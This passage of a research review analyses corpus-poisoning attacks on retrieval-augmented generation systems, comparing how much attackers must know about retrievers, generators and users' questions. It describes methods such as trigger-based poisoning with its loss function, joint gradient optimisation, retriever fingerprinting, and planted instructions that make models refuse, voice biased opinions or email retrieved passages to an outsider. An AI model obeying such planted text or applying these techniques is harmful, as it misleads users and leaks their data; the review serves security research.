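GASLITE's text ranked first for every question on every retriever, while the toxic statement alone never reached the top ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on three more recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, and GASLITE reached the top ten every time. Two of the three are based on large language models, so a larger and newer design did not protect against an attacker who knew the exact question and had the weights.

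The results for ANCE show that a low success rate can be misleading. A single HotFlip text made to match all the questions reached the top 20 for only 1% of them, but HotFlip texts made to match one question each reached the top ten every time. An attacker who wants to change one answer has the easier task. Zhong and colleagues' result of 0.0% on DPR therefore does not mean that DPR protects a RAG system. In Kim and colleagues' tests with DPR, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 80% of the target questions from Natural Questions.

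GASLITE can also promote text across a whole subject. In one test with the E5 retriever, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten advertisements for it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting rival brands. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone. Ten optimised versions reached it for 76% of the phone-buying questions that the attack had not used. An established brand such as the iPhone appeared for 75%.

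The GASLITE paper also tested its attack on OpenWebUI, a chat application that lets users question their own documents and uses MiniLM by default. The test reused ten texts already optimised for MiniLM, without tailoring them to the application. All ten contained negative statements about Harry Potter. The knowledge base was the seven Harry Potter books, with the texts inserted at random points in the first. OpenWebUI split the books into passages in its own way and passed the top three to GPT-4o-mini. Of 20 questions about the character, 65% retrieved a planted text and 35% received an answer with a negative view of him. The same statements without the optimised part were retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

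This is the best evidence that a public model helps an attacker. Knowing the application's default setting was enough to prepare the texts without sending the application any questions. However, the team installed the application and supplied the documents themselves, so the test doesn't show how often operators keep the default.

### When copying the question is enough

In PoisonedRAG, access to the retriever's weights made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. The black-box version puts the target question in front of the false text, while the white-box version uses gradients to choose the words that go there. With PaLM 2 as the generator, each version succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions.

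*RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) compared the two versions again, using smaller open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, as generators and a stricter rule for counting successes. On Natural Questions, the white-box version succeeded 59% of the time with Llama 2 and 65% with Vicuna, compared with 54% and 61% for the black-box version. On MS MARCO, the white-box version was three percentage points ahead with one generator and one point behind with the other. With only 100 questions per collection, differences of this size could be due to chance.

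Both comparisons used Contriever, which is a serious limitation. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's table, repeating the question worked better on Contriever than on any other retriever, and it failed more than half the time on four of the others. An attacker who tested only Contriever might wrongly conclude that the weights are useless.

But the two kinds of document also differ in their relevance to the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toxic statements were about something else, so their retrieval depended entirely on the added tokens. PoisonedRAG's false text answers the question, and it took 48% of the places on Natural Questions without any addition. A false answer that reads like a real one should also depend less on added text with other retrievers. Confundo, the attack by Hu and colleagues, supports this, since its short, fluent texts were retrieved almost every time even by retrievers that the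 team had not used to prepare them.

The weights probably add little when the attacker is planting a false answer to one known question. They matter more when the planted text is about something other than the question, such as a hidden instruction or an advertisement, or when it must be retrieved for many different questions. They also help when attackers compete with each other. In Chen and colleagues' contests, GASLITE, which uses the weights, kept nearly all of its places, while the black-box version of PoisonedRAG lost most of its own.

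### Preparing texts on a different retriever

An attacker who doesn't know the operator's retriever could optimise a text on a public one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Texts optimised with HotFlip rarely transfer. Zhong and colleagues report success rates below 0.5% between similar retrievers, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no transfer between different families. Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers against each other and found that most of the success rates were 0.0%.

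HotFlip texts also had no effect on BM25, the keyword-matching method. Zhong and colleagues added 50 texts optimised for Contriever, and BM25 returned none of them in its top 20. When they optimised texts for BM25 itself, the best result was one common word repeated 50 times, which did not work either. These failures show only that one text cannot contain the keywords of many unrelated questions. An attacker can still poison keyword search with a false document about a single question, because it contains the right keywords anyway. In Choi and colleagues' tests, such documents took almost four of the top five places with BM25.

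RefineRAG transfers much better than HotFlip. A language model first writes several false passages for a target question, and the attack keeps those that make a small Llama model give the target answer. A second language model then proposes alternatives for individual words that would fit the sentence, and the attack chooses the ones that bring the passage closest to the question according to Contriever. The result is still readable. Wang and colleagues added five of these passages per question and tested them on three retrievers, with Llama 2 as the generator:

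- On Contriever, the retriever they had used to choose the words, the attack succeeded on 90% of the questions from Natural Questions.
- On Contriever-ms, it succeeded on 82%.
- On ANCE, it succeeded on at most 70%.

Wang and colleagues call this strong transferability. But Contriever-ms is a close relative of Contriever, and the drop was larger on MS MARCO, from 83% to 64%. It is also unclear whether the optimisation transferred or whether the passages would have worked on the other retrievers without it. When they left out the word-by-word stage, the attack still succeeded on 86% of the questions with Contriever, only four points less. They did not test the unoptimised passages on ANCE, which would settle the question. They acknowledge that the method assumes some similarity between the attacker's retriever and the operator's, and that very different designs need more research.

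An experiment by Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, helps explain why readable texts transfer and random-looking ones do not. They optimised questions rather than documents, adding a string of tokens to an ordinary question so that a chosen retriever would return an unrelated passage. When the strings were unrestricted, 99.2% of them contained at least one word from the passage. These strings worked on the chosen retriever 99.4% of the time and on other retrievers 56.2% of the time.

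The next experiment barred the optimiser from using the half of the vocabulary most closely related to the passage. The strings still worked on the intended retriever 91.4% of the time, but on other retrievers only 3.0% of the time. Words shared with the passage seem to have caused most of the transfer, presumably because every retriever learns that texts with the same words are related. The rest of the effect came from peculiarities of a single model.

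If documents behave the same way, a false passage that uses the natural vocabulary of its subject should work on most retrievers, regardless of who trained them. Privately fine-tuning a retriever would then protect it against HotFlip's word lists but not against a plausible false article.

### Whether an operator can hide its retriever

Many systems do not reveal which embedding model they use. Garra and colleagues used a method they call TellTail to test whether an outsider can identify the model by asking the system questions. They ran 53 retrievers in turn and gave the attacker access to 19 of them. The attacker had to name the model if it was one of those 19 and otherwise answer that it was unknown.

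The method depends on what the system shows users. If they can see the retrieved passages, the attacker asks 20 ordinary questions and checks which candidate retriever would have ranked the passages the same way. This identified all 53 retrievers correctly when the passages were shown in order, even with only the top two per question.

An attacker who sees only the final answer can test for a particular retriever with strings that work on that retriever alone. For each candidate, Garra and colleagues wrote ten questions about an ordinary subject, such as George Washington, and added a string that would make that candidate return passages about Harry Potter. An answer about Harry Potter suggests that the system uses that retriever. On the intended retriever, an average of 90 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with about four on the others. The attacker needed 190 questions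 and reached the right result for 49 of the 53 retrievers, or 92.5%. When the system showed its top three passages in no particular order, the same approach was right for 94.3% of the retrievers but needed 400 questions.

These percentages make the method look slightly better than it is, because an attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right for 34 of the 53 retrievers, or 64%. In a test on OpenWebUI with most of its default settings and a reranker, the method was right for 44 retrievers. It missed three of the 19 candidates and gave a wrong name to six models outside the list, in one case mistaking a model for a later release in the same series. That mistake might matter little to the attacker if texts written for one release also work on the other, but the study did not test this.

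OpenWebUI rewrites users' questions before it searches, and this was the main obstacle. Because of the rewriting, the share of optimised questions whose top three passages were all about Harry Potter fell from 96% to 84%. The reranker made almost no difference.

Garra and colleagues conclude that hiding the embedding model offers little protection against someone who can query the system. Their evidence supports this for systems like the ones they tested, but they used only their own installations, not a commercial service, and left out systems that combine embeddings with keyword search. The attacker also had to know a subject that the knowledge base covers. The optimised questions can look odd, so an operator who reads the logs might notice 190 of them.

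TellTail does not help an attacker who cannot query the system. The retriever behind a bank's internal assistant may therefore stay secret from outsiders, although a public job advertisement or technical blog post could still reveal it. If the model was trained privately, TellTail can at best return "unknown", and it cannot supply the weights.

For a public chatbot with a public retriever, the study strengthens Zou and colleagues' use of Kerckhoffs' principle. They assumed that the attacker knows the retriever, and TellTail is a practical way to identify it. However, TellTail requires access to the deployed system, which Zou and colleagues' threat model does not give the attacker.

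### The generator's weights

An attacker usually doesn't need to tailor a poisoned document to the generator's weights, because different generators interpret a false statement in plain language in much the same way. The false texts in PoisonedRAG worked on eight generators, although the attacker could not query the deployed models. RefineRAG selected its passages with a small Llama model, and they succeeded on 81% to 92% of the questions from Natural Questions across six generators, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

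Zhurekbay and colleagues compared generators and found that the most effective kind of document varied between them, so knowing which generator the operator uses can still help an attacker. The attacker can find the best kind by trying a few drafts on the same generator, which requires an account with the provider but not access to the weights.

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with the weights of both the retriever and the generator. Earlier attacks of this kind optimised a document for the retriever and then for the generator, so changes in one stage could undo progress in the other. Joint-GCG uses both models' gradients at once. The retriever's gradient shows which tokens would bring the document closer to the question, and the generator's shows which would make the target answer more likely.

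The two models have different vocabularies and split text into tokens differently, so the gradients do not line up at first. The attack translates the retriever's gradient into the generator's vocabulary, using the tokens that the two models share to learn the translation. It then spreads the result over individual characters and regroups them into the generator's tokens. Finally, it combines the two:

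G = (1 − α) G_gen + α G_ret

G_gen is the generator's gradient, G_ret is the retriever's translated gradient, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts α as it runs to account for how securely the document ranks among the retrieved passages.

Joint-GCG, which usually added one poisoned document per question, had a success rate 5% higher on average than earlier methods, and up to 25% higher. On generators it had not been optimised against, it succeeded at most 57% of the time. That is good for text tuned to another model's weights. RefineRAG's readable passages did better on unfamiliar generators, but they had the advantage of five documents per question.

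Joint-GCG also assumes access that Kim and colleagues' attacker may not have. To set α, the attacker looks at the passages the system retrieves for the target question, which requires a system that cites its sources or a substitute collection. *Joint-GCG* includes tests with synthetic collections for this reason. The gain from combining the gradients is modest for an attack that needs the weights of both models.

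### When embeddings come from a paid service

Some operators buy their embeddings from a company such as OpenAI, which does not release the weights. Anyone with an account can still send a question and a draft document to the same model, receive both vectors, and calculate exactly how similar they are. The attacker lacks only the gradients, so HotFlip and GASLITE do not work in their original form.

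RefineRAG's search needs only similarity scores, so in principle an attacker could run it on a paid embedding service. It would take more requests than a gradient-based search, because the attacker has to embed every candidate text to learn its score. With the settings in the paper, the search tries 20 alternatives for each replaceable word, keeps the three best versions and runs for ten rounds. For a passage with 12 replaceable words, the attacker would have to embed up to 20 × 12 × 3 × 10 = 7,200 short texts. That is a small job for a service built to process whole document collections.

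Garra and colleagues provide some direct evidence that optimisation works without access to a model's weights. One of their 19 candidates was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for which they used RASLITE, an extension of GASLITE to closed models. They relaxed the vocabulary restrictions to reduce the cost and difficulty. The method missed three candidates in the OpenWebUI test, but this model was not one of them. They optimised questions rather than documents, so the result does not give a success rate for poisoning.

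A paid service also records the attacker's drafts, but the provider holds that record, and the operator would see nothing unusual in its own logs. Outsiders cannot run an embedding model that a company uses only internally, so Kim and colleagues' assumption does not cover it. Against such a model, an attacker would have to rely on transfer from another model or on a plausible false text.

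## How much the attacker must know about users' questions

Kim and colleagues' assumption covers what an attacker can do to the knowledge base and the models, but not what the attacker knows about the system's users. A poisoned document has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it, so the attacker must predict at least part of what users will ask. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each PoisonedRAG document targets one of 200 questions that the attacker knows word for word, while the documents in the two refusal attacks target any question that contains "iPhone".

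Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know every target question, attackers who know what kind of question to expect, and attackers who know almost nothing. Attackers in other studies fall between these levels or know even less. The table lists six levels of knowledge from most to least, using the example of an attacker who wants to influence what a shopping assistant tells people about phones.

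| Version | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Someone will ask "Which phone has the best battery?" in those words |
| Paraphrase | Someone will ask which phone has the best battery, but the wording is uncertain |
| Trigger | Some questions will contain the word "iPhone" |
| Topic | Some questions will be about buying a phone |
| Sample of typical questions | What users have asked on many subjects, but not what they will ask next |
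| Nothing | No questions at all, only the retriever and perhaps the kind of documents it searches |

### When users reword the question

PoisonedRAG belongs in the first row because Zou and colleagues put the exact target question at the start of each document. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that such a document works only for that wording. They write that an attack using a document written for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" will fail if the user instead asks "Who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI?"

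This is an untested illustration, and it is probably too strong, because the two questions mean the same thing and an embedding model should give them similar vectors. The false text in PoisonedRAG also succeeded on most questions without the copied question in front of it.

Rewording the questions does weaken these attacks considerably, though. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the earlier attacks lost 40% to 50% of their success, while Confundo, which they had trained on reworded questions, lost only 7%. An attacker who prepares for different wordings can therefore avoid most of the loss.

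Ben-Tov and Sharif added sample questions about a subject to a planted text, then tested it with other questions about the same subject. The attack failed on every retriever except Contriever. Copying the exact question had worked much better, so copied questions seem to help mainly when users ask those same questions.

Even an attacker who guesses exactly what a user will type may not know what query the retriever will receive, because software can change the wording. OpenWebUI rewrites questions before searching, and the agent that Zou and colleagues tested wrote its own search queries.

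### A name as the trigger

An attacker using *Phantom*, one of the refusal attacks in Kim and colleagues' tests, needs to anticipate only one word or name in users' questions. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) designed a single poisoned document to be retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as "Netflix" or "LeBron James". The attacker picks a name that people are likely to type anyway, so users activate the attack without knowing it.

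To build the document, the attacker collects n ordinary questions that do not contain the trigger. They need not have anything in common. The attacker then makes a second copy of each question with the trigger t added at the end, and looks for the text p that minimises

L(p) = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ ⊕ t) ]

Here sim is the retriever's similarity score and qⱼ ⊕ t is question qⱼ followed by the trigger. The loss falls when the document moves closer to the questions with the trigger or further from those without it. For example, a hypothetical document that scores 0.3 against the questions without the trigger and 0.8 against those with it has a loss of −0.5.

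The subtraction makes the attack selective. Without it, the search could produce a text that resembles questions in general, which the retriever would return to everyone. The two copies of a question differ only in the trigger, so its subject largely cancels out. This is easiest to see when the retriever uses the dot product, because the loss then becomes

L(p) = −f_T(p) · (1/n) Σ [ f_Q(qⱼ ⊕ t) − f_Q(qⱼ) ]

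Each bracket is the shift in a question's vector when someone adds the trigger. The attacker looks for a text whose vector points in the direction of the average shift, which is why one document can work for questions about many topics.

Chaudhari and colleagues use HotFlip to search for the text that gets the document retrieved, so the attacker needs the weights of some retriever. A simpler method, repeating the trigger several times, never got the document into the top results. The rest of the document contains an instruction to the generator and, for some models, a string of tokens optimised to overcome the model's safety training.

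### What Phantom achieved

The main tests used the MS MARCO dataset, the Contriever retriever and five retrieved passages. Each trigger was tested on 25 real questions that already contained the name. One poisoned document was enough for the attack, and the retriever missed it for 0% to 10.7% of the questions, depending on the trigger. The table shows how often each generator did what the attacker wanted, before and after the attack.

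| Goal and trigger | Gemma 2B | Vicuna 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer: iPhone | 52% → 93% | 13% → 88% | 49% → 80% | 7% → 75% |
| Refuse to answer: Netflix | 51% → 87% | 33% → 97% | 57% → 85% | 12% → 93% |
| Refuse to answer: Spotify | 51% → 92% | 16% → 100% | 57% → 67% | 19% → 81% |
| Biased opinion: Amazon | 0% → 80% | 0% → 89% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 88% |
| Biased opinion: LeBron James | 0% → 91% | 0% → 81% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 96% |
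| Biased opinion: Xbox | 0% → 88% | 0% → 88% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 85% |

The refusal figures are hard to interpret because some generators often refused even without the attack. Gemma 7B refused 57% of the Spotify questions before the attack and 67% after it. The results for biased opinions are clearer because no model had expressed the planted opinion before the attack. However, the planted opinions were crude, since the instruction told the model to begin by declaring its hatred of the subject, which most users would find suspicious.

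The instruction alone was often not enough to make Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B give biased opinions. Adding the optimised string raised the attack's success rate by about 38 percentage points on average, but an attacker needs a generator's weights to produce that string. On closed models, Chaudhari and colleagues used only the instruction and tested whether it made them refuse to answer. The attack succeeded on 51% to 68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4.

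They also tried to extract the retrieved passages. Vicuna repeated long stretches of them word for word, while Llama 3 and Gemma repeated less. These passages were shown only to the person who asked the question. In a more worrying test, they gave Llama 3 8B a tool for sending email and planted an instruction to send the passages to an outside address, where an attacker could read them. The model used the tool correctly for 64% of the questions that mentioned Marilyn Monroe.

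Chaudhari and colleagues ran their final test on ChatRTX, Nvidia's application for answering questions about the files on a user's own computer. They knew that it used a Mistral model as the generator but not which retriever it used, so they prepared their documents using the retriever Contriever. With Nvidia's default collection of gaming articles and the trigger "Xbox", the application retrieved the planted document first and gave the hostile answer. With a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and the trigger "credit", it repeated the emails it had retrieved.

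The attack's transfer to ChatRTX is surprising, because texts optimised with HotFlip rarely work on a different retriever. Chaudhari and colleagues give examples from ChatRTX rather than a success rate, so their test shows that the attack can transfer but not how often. The main results may also overstate the attack's success because they were obtained with Contriever. Kim and colleagues' two refusal attacks succeeded far less often with DPR than with Contriever.

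### From one name to a group of terms

An attack that targets only questions containing a single name misses many of the questions an attacker might care about. Someone who wants to influence answers about the US Republican Party would have to cover questions that mention Donald Trump, red states or the pro-life movement without naming the party. Xue and colleagues designed BadRAG to target groups of related terms like these.

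In BadRAG, the attacker first collects frequent terms from news sites or Wikipedia, then optimises one passage for each term. The contrastive loss is much like the one in *TrojanRAG*, but it is used to change the passage rather than the retriever. To reduce the number of passages needed, the attacker groups the finished passages by the similarity of their vectors and optimises the passage at the centre of each group again for all the terms in that group.

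Merging greatly increases the share of triggered questions that the passages reach. In tests by Xue and colleagues, ten merged passages reached 98.2% of these questions, while 200 passages optimised for the whole set of terms from the start reached only about 72%.

That figure is for Contriever. The next table shows how often a poisoned passage reached the top ten for questions containing a trigger. SQuAD is another collection of questions about Wikipedia articles.

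| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 16.9% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| ANCE, trained on MS MARCO | 74.9% | 29.6% | 81.5% |

Without a trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.54%, so the attack was highly selective on all three. DPR and ANCE were each hardest to attack on the collection they had trained on. This fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's suggestion that retrievers are more vulnerable on questions unlike those in their training data. If so, a ready-made retriever might be easier to attack on a company's specialised documents than on a standard test collection.

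A small knowledge base may also have helped BadRAG, because a smaller collection usually contains fewer passages that compete closely with the poisoned ones for each question. Xue and colleagues describe ten passages as 0.04% of the collection, which implies about 25,000 passages. The standard version of Natural Questions has 2.7 million.

BadRAG also shows that a poisoned document doesn't have to be false. Openly hostile text about Trump made only 4% of GPT-4's answers negative. When Xue and colleagues used real articles that were critical of him, 72% of the answers were negative, compared with 0.2% without the attack. For questions about TikTok the rate rose from 3% to 79%, and for questions about Chinese people from 0% to 30%. Fact-checking each statement would not catch a one-sided selection of accurate ones.

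### A topic or a sample of questions

An attacker who knows only the topic cannot count on any particular word appearing in a user's question. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this the most realistic case, because people who try to manipulate search results usually care about a topic and do not control how anyone phrases a question. For each of eight topics that recur in MS MARCO, including Harry Potter, they gave the attacker half of the real questions and used the other half for testing.

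Ten texts optimised with GASLITE and added to a collection of 8.8 million passages reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers. On Contriever, a single text reached the top ten for all the unseen questions. The attacker doesn't need real questions from users, since a language model can write the sample questions used to optimise the texts.

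A sample of questions from every subject is much less useful to the attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker 25,000 varied questions from MS MARCO and tested the attack on about 7,000 others. When the attacker added only one text, it never reached the top ten results. With 100 texts, at least one reached the top ten for between 5% and 20% of the test questions on most retrievers.

One text can match many questions more easily when they share a subject, largely because of geometry. The text's vector has to be close to the average of the questions' vectors. Questions about one subject point in similar directions, so their average is close to all of them. If the vectors of n questions are at right angles to each other, a text can have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√n to all of them, which is 0.1 for 100 questions. Real questions are never quite so unrelated, but a genuine passage about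 a question's subject will normally rank above a text that is slightly similar to everything.

Zhong and colleagues also worked from a sample of varied questions. They reported much higher rates on Contriever, where an unusually long vector can make up for a direction that matches the question poorly. Their results on other retrievers were far lower.

### Attackers who have seen no questions

*Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from a well-known mistake by Google's AI search. A user had asked about cheese that would not stick to pizza, and Google suggested adding non-toxic glue, an idea from a joke on Reddit. The joke was probably not an attack, and its author had no need to predict the question. An absurd statement can thus reach a user by luck, but an attacker would want a more reliable method.

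The attacker in this study has the retriever's weights but does not know the users' questions, the contents of the target's knowledge base or the generator's weights. Tan and colleagues use sample documents in place of the missing questions. They feed these documents into the question encoder and look for a text that is close to all of them on average. Zhong and colleagues ran the same search with questions. Tan and colleagues assume that the documents in a knowledge base indicate what people will ask about.

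Tan and colleagues first optimised the whole text for retrieval and the final answer together, but training was unstable, and neither retrieval nor the attack's success improved much. They then split the text into one part for the retriever, one for the attacker's message and one that makes the generator more likely to comply. They trained the first and last parts separately before coordinating them. They report that documents built this way can manipulate a RAG system's answers, including by making it promote a brand in response to unrelated questions.

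This attacker knows more than the description suggests. The method needs a sample of documents that resemble the target's, and Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly what kind of sources the system uses. Similar documents are easy to obtain if the system uses Wikipedia, but if it uses a hospital's internal guidelines, an outsider might find obtaining them as hard as guessing the questions.

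Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also do without questions. Their attack starts with an existing document and produces a meaningless text with nearly the same vector, which the retriever should rank about where it ranks the original. A small model changes the vectors of the document's tokens, and a second model turns the result back into text. The first model minimises

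L = D − min(C, λ)

D is the squared distance between the original and altered vectors, and C measures how far the new words differ from the old ones. The cap λ, set to 5, keeps the search from losing too much similarity as it changes the words.

One test used the top-ranked document for each of up to 100 questions per collection and added one altered version of it. On Natural Questions, the method's altered version reached the top ten 49% of the time. HotFlip's did so 77% of the time, but took almost ten minutes per document instead of about two, and its text was much less like normal language. The method never sees the question in this test, but it starts from the document that ranks first for that question, so an attacker would need to know which document that is.

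In the second test, the attacker doesn't have this advantage. Li, Lupart and colleagues group the documents in the collection by similarity and alter the one nearest the centre of each group. On the Touché-2020 collection, they achieved a high success rate by adding about 38 texts, equal to 0.01% of the collection.

But an added text counts as a success here if it ranks above just the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easy when a question has many relevant documents. Touché-2020 has an average of 19 per question. On another dataset, with 95 per question, the first test had a success rate of 98%, but the altered text reached the top ten for only 43% of the questions. Adding random noise to the vectors had a success rate of 74% and reached the top ten for 2% of the questions.

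These texts also contain no false claim or instruction, and Li, Lupart and colleagues did not connect the retriever to a generator. Their attack could fill the search results with nonsense, but an attacker who wanted a particular answer would have to add a message to the texts. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, the retriever returned the texts much less often.

### Do tests with exact questions exaggerate the danger?

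Several of these researchers criticise PoisonedRAG and similar studies for assuming that the attacker knows the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif call attacks on a single known question oversimplified, and Li, Lupart and colleagues worry that methods developed on known questions may not work on others.

The measurements partly support this criticism. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of questions in the expected wording and 50% of reworded ones, and one user in five uses the expected wording. The overall success rate is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. A test that used only the expected wording would overstate the attack's reach by reporting 90%, but a 58% success rate is still a serious problem.

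The usual reply is that attackers can predict the questions they care about most. Nearly everyone who asks about a company's reputation will type its name, which is all a trigger attack needs. Product comparisons are predictable too. Ben-Tov and Sharif used questions written by a language model to prepare advertisements for their invented phone brand. The advertisements reached the top ten for most of the questions held back for testing. The same model wrote the test questions, so real buyers' questions might vary more, but the attacker had no access to anyone's search history. Some software also reuses a question template, for example to check each new supplier for past fraud, and an attacker who learns the template knows the exact wording.

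However, predictable questions attract competition. If an attacker can guess that thousands of people will ask which phone to buy, so can phone companies and reviewers, and the knowledge base will probably contain many good answers. Rival attackers can guess it too, and Chen and colleagues found that competition can badly hurt an attack. Obscure questions have fewer competing pages but are harder to foresee. The easiest targets are probably questions that one attacker can predict and that are of little interest to anyone else, such as whether a small local company is trustworthy.

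## How far prior attack studies share the assumption

Studies of RAG poisoning differ in what the attacker knows about users' questions. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that their assumption agrees with existing research, citing the study by Zhong and colleagues, PoisonedRAG, Phantom and BadRAG. They assume that the attacker can add documents and run both the retriever and the generator, but cannot retrain either model. All four studies fit the assumption that the attacker can add documents but cannot retrain the models. They fit less well with the assumption that the attacker can run both models.

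### The four studies cited

Zhong and colleagues attacked search systems without a generator, so the part of Kim and colleagues' assumption about running a generator does not apply. Besides the ability to run the retriever, the attacker needs its gradients, which HotFlip requires, and examples of what users ask, neither of which the assumption mentions. Li and colleagues, who reran the attack, point out that it assumes access to a complete training set of questions and relies on the resulting texts also working for new ones.

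PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, gives its attacker less access than Kim and colleagues do. The attacker cannot query the operator's generator in either of the paper's two settings, and cannot query the retriever in the black-box setting. The attacker does run a language model to check draft texts, but it need not be the operator's. PoisonedRAG therefore fits the assumption only if "execute the generator" can mean running some other language model.

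Phantom first assumes an attacker who has the weights of both the retriever and the generator. Chaudhari and colleagues also test attackers with less access, who lack the generator's weights when attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and don't know the retriever when attacking ChatRTX.

Later overviews therefore disagree on how to classify Phantom. Tran and colleagues describe it as white-box for both the retriever and the generator. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which compares 13 attacks, lists Phantom as using the retriever's parameters but not the generator's. Each description is accurate for some of Phantom's experiments.

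BadRAG also needs the retriever's weights but not the generator's, since it worked on GPT-4, a closed model. TrojanRAG needs very different access because its attacker trains the retriever. In both attacks, the trigger is in the user's question, although Mohanty and colleagues group them together and write that such attacks put it in the knowledge base instead.

The four studies also differ in how many documents they add. Zhong and colleagues added as many as 500 to a collection, and Zou and colleagues added five per target question. Phantom needed one per trigger, and BadRAG used ten for a whole group of terms.

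Kim and colleagues are therefore right that earlier attackers add documents and leave the models unchanged. Their claim is less precise about how the attacks are carried out, since PoisonedRAG's attacker may have no access to the operator's models, while the other three attacks need the retriever's gradients.

The choice of studies also makes the assumption look more widely shared. Kim and colleagues mention TrojanRAG elsewhere in their paper as an example of corpus poisoning, but they leave it out when citing support for the assumption, which it would contradict. None of the benchmark's 13 attacks changes a model, but this is partly because Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that modify the retriever, which they treat as a separate and often unrealistic category.

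### A false claim split between two documents

A newer attack makes more use of the ability to run the generator. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim between two documents, neither of which states it. In the paper's example, the user asks who won the 2018 football World Cup, which France won, and the attacker wants the answer "Argentina". One document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the same team won both those games and the 2018 World Cup. A generator given both documents can infer the false answer.

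This attack does not meet the generation condition as Zou and colleagues define it, because neither document alone produces the target answer. It also makes the retrieval condition stricter, since the retriever must select both documents. If each had an independent 90% chance of reaching the top-k, both would reach it 81% of the time. To improve the odds, the attacker gives each document a heading that repeats the question and adds invented metadata at the end.

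The generator may still base its answer on a genuine passage that gives the correct answer directly, so the attacker adds short endings to the poisoned documents. Some endings make the documents look authoritative, and others make the generator more likely to connect them. The attacker can find good endings without gradients by sending questions through a public interface, observing the answers, and using a statistical model to choose which endings to try next.

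InceptionRAG succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions against a defence that looks for abnormal attention patterns in the generator, compared with 16.7% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. Larger language models were more vulnerable, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their stronger reasoning. They also argue that each document seems unrelated to the question when read alone, but that is hard to reconcile with a heading that repeats the question, which a filter could look for.

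InceptionRAG's threat model is ambiguous in the same way as the word "execute" in Kim and colleagues' assumption. It gives the attacker access to "the LLM via its public API", which could mean an ordinary account with the model's provider, but it also lets the attacker see the system's final answers. An attacker with only a provider account could test how the model reads two draft documents, but not whether the operator's retriever would retrieve them.

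### Threat models in eight papers from 2026

The next table compares InceptionRAG's threat model with those of four other attacks and three defences. TriShieldRAG is the three-layer defence by Mohanty and colleagues. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters out retrieved documents that differ from the majority. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model that writes the answer from reading the retrieved text directly.

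In all eight studies, the attacker can add documents but cannot change the deployed models. "Not stated" means that the threat model does not settle the point.

| Attack or defence | Documents allowed | Reading the knowledge base | Retriever | Generator | Target question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confundo, Hu and colleagues | No stated limit; one short text per question in the main tests | No | Unknown; no queries | Unknown; no queries | Known, but users may reword it |
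| RefineRAG, Wang and colleagues | A small number; five per question in the tests | Not stated | No access to its internals; Contriever serves as a stand-in | No access to its internals; another model checks the drafts | Known |
| DenialRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | One, of at most 100 words | No | Unknown; no queries | Unknown; no queries | Known, along with the correct answer |
| *ToxicRAG* | One per question | Not stated | Attacker does not use its identity or weights | Attacker does not use its weights, prompt or outputs | Known |
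| InceptionRAG, Zhang and colleagues | A small number, with two or more working together | Not stated | No access to its internals | No access to its internals, but the attacker can send questions and see answers | Known |
| TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues | A limited number; five per question in the main test | No | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues | Must be fewer than half of the retrieved passages | Attacker knows its subject area | Attacker knows the model family | Queries not stated | Known |
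| Cordon-MAS, Yu and colleagues | One in the standard test, several in a harder one | As in Confundo | As in Confundo | As in Confundo | As in Confundo |

Most of these attackers have less access to the models than Kim and colleagues allow, but all of them know the target question. Phantom, BadRAG and the attack by Zhong and colleagues do not require the attacker to know it.

Zhurekbay and colleagues exclude trigger attacks from their threat model because, they argue, the attacker must control words in the user's question. Artificial triggers such as "cf" do require this, but Phantom's do not, because they are names that users type anyway.

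The studies also limit documents in different ways. ToxicRAG and DenialRAG limit what the attacker adds, while Quan and colleagues limit what the retriever returns. They assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, which allows at most two poisoned passages out of five. The standard PoisonedRAG attack adds five documents and often fills all five places, so it would break this assumption without exceeding any limit on the attacker.

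The only attacker ability that all of these studies assume is adding documents, and they mostly support this assumption with examples such as editable Wikipedia pages and public forums. *ToxicRAG* states more cautiously that whether a deployment "grants such write access is outside the scope of the evaluation". The agreement among these papers therefore shows that the assumption is common among researchers, but not how often real systems let outsiders add text.

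### Different meanings of "black-box"

Several of these papers call their attacker "black-box" but allow different things:

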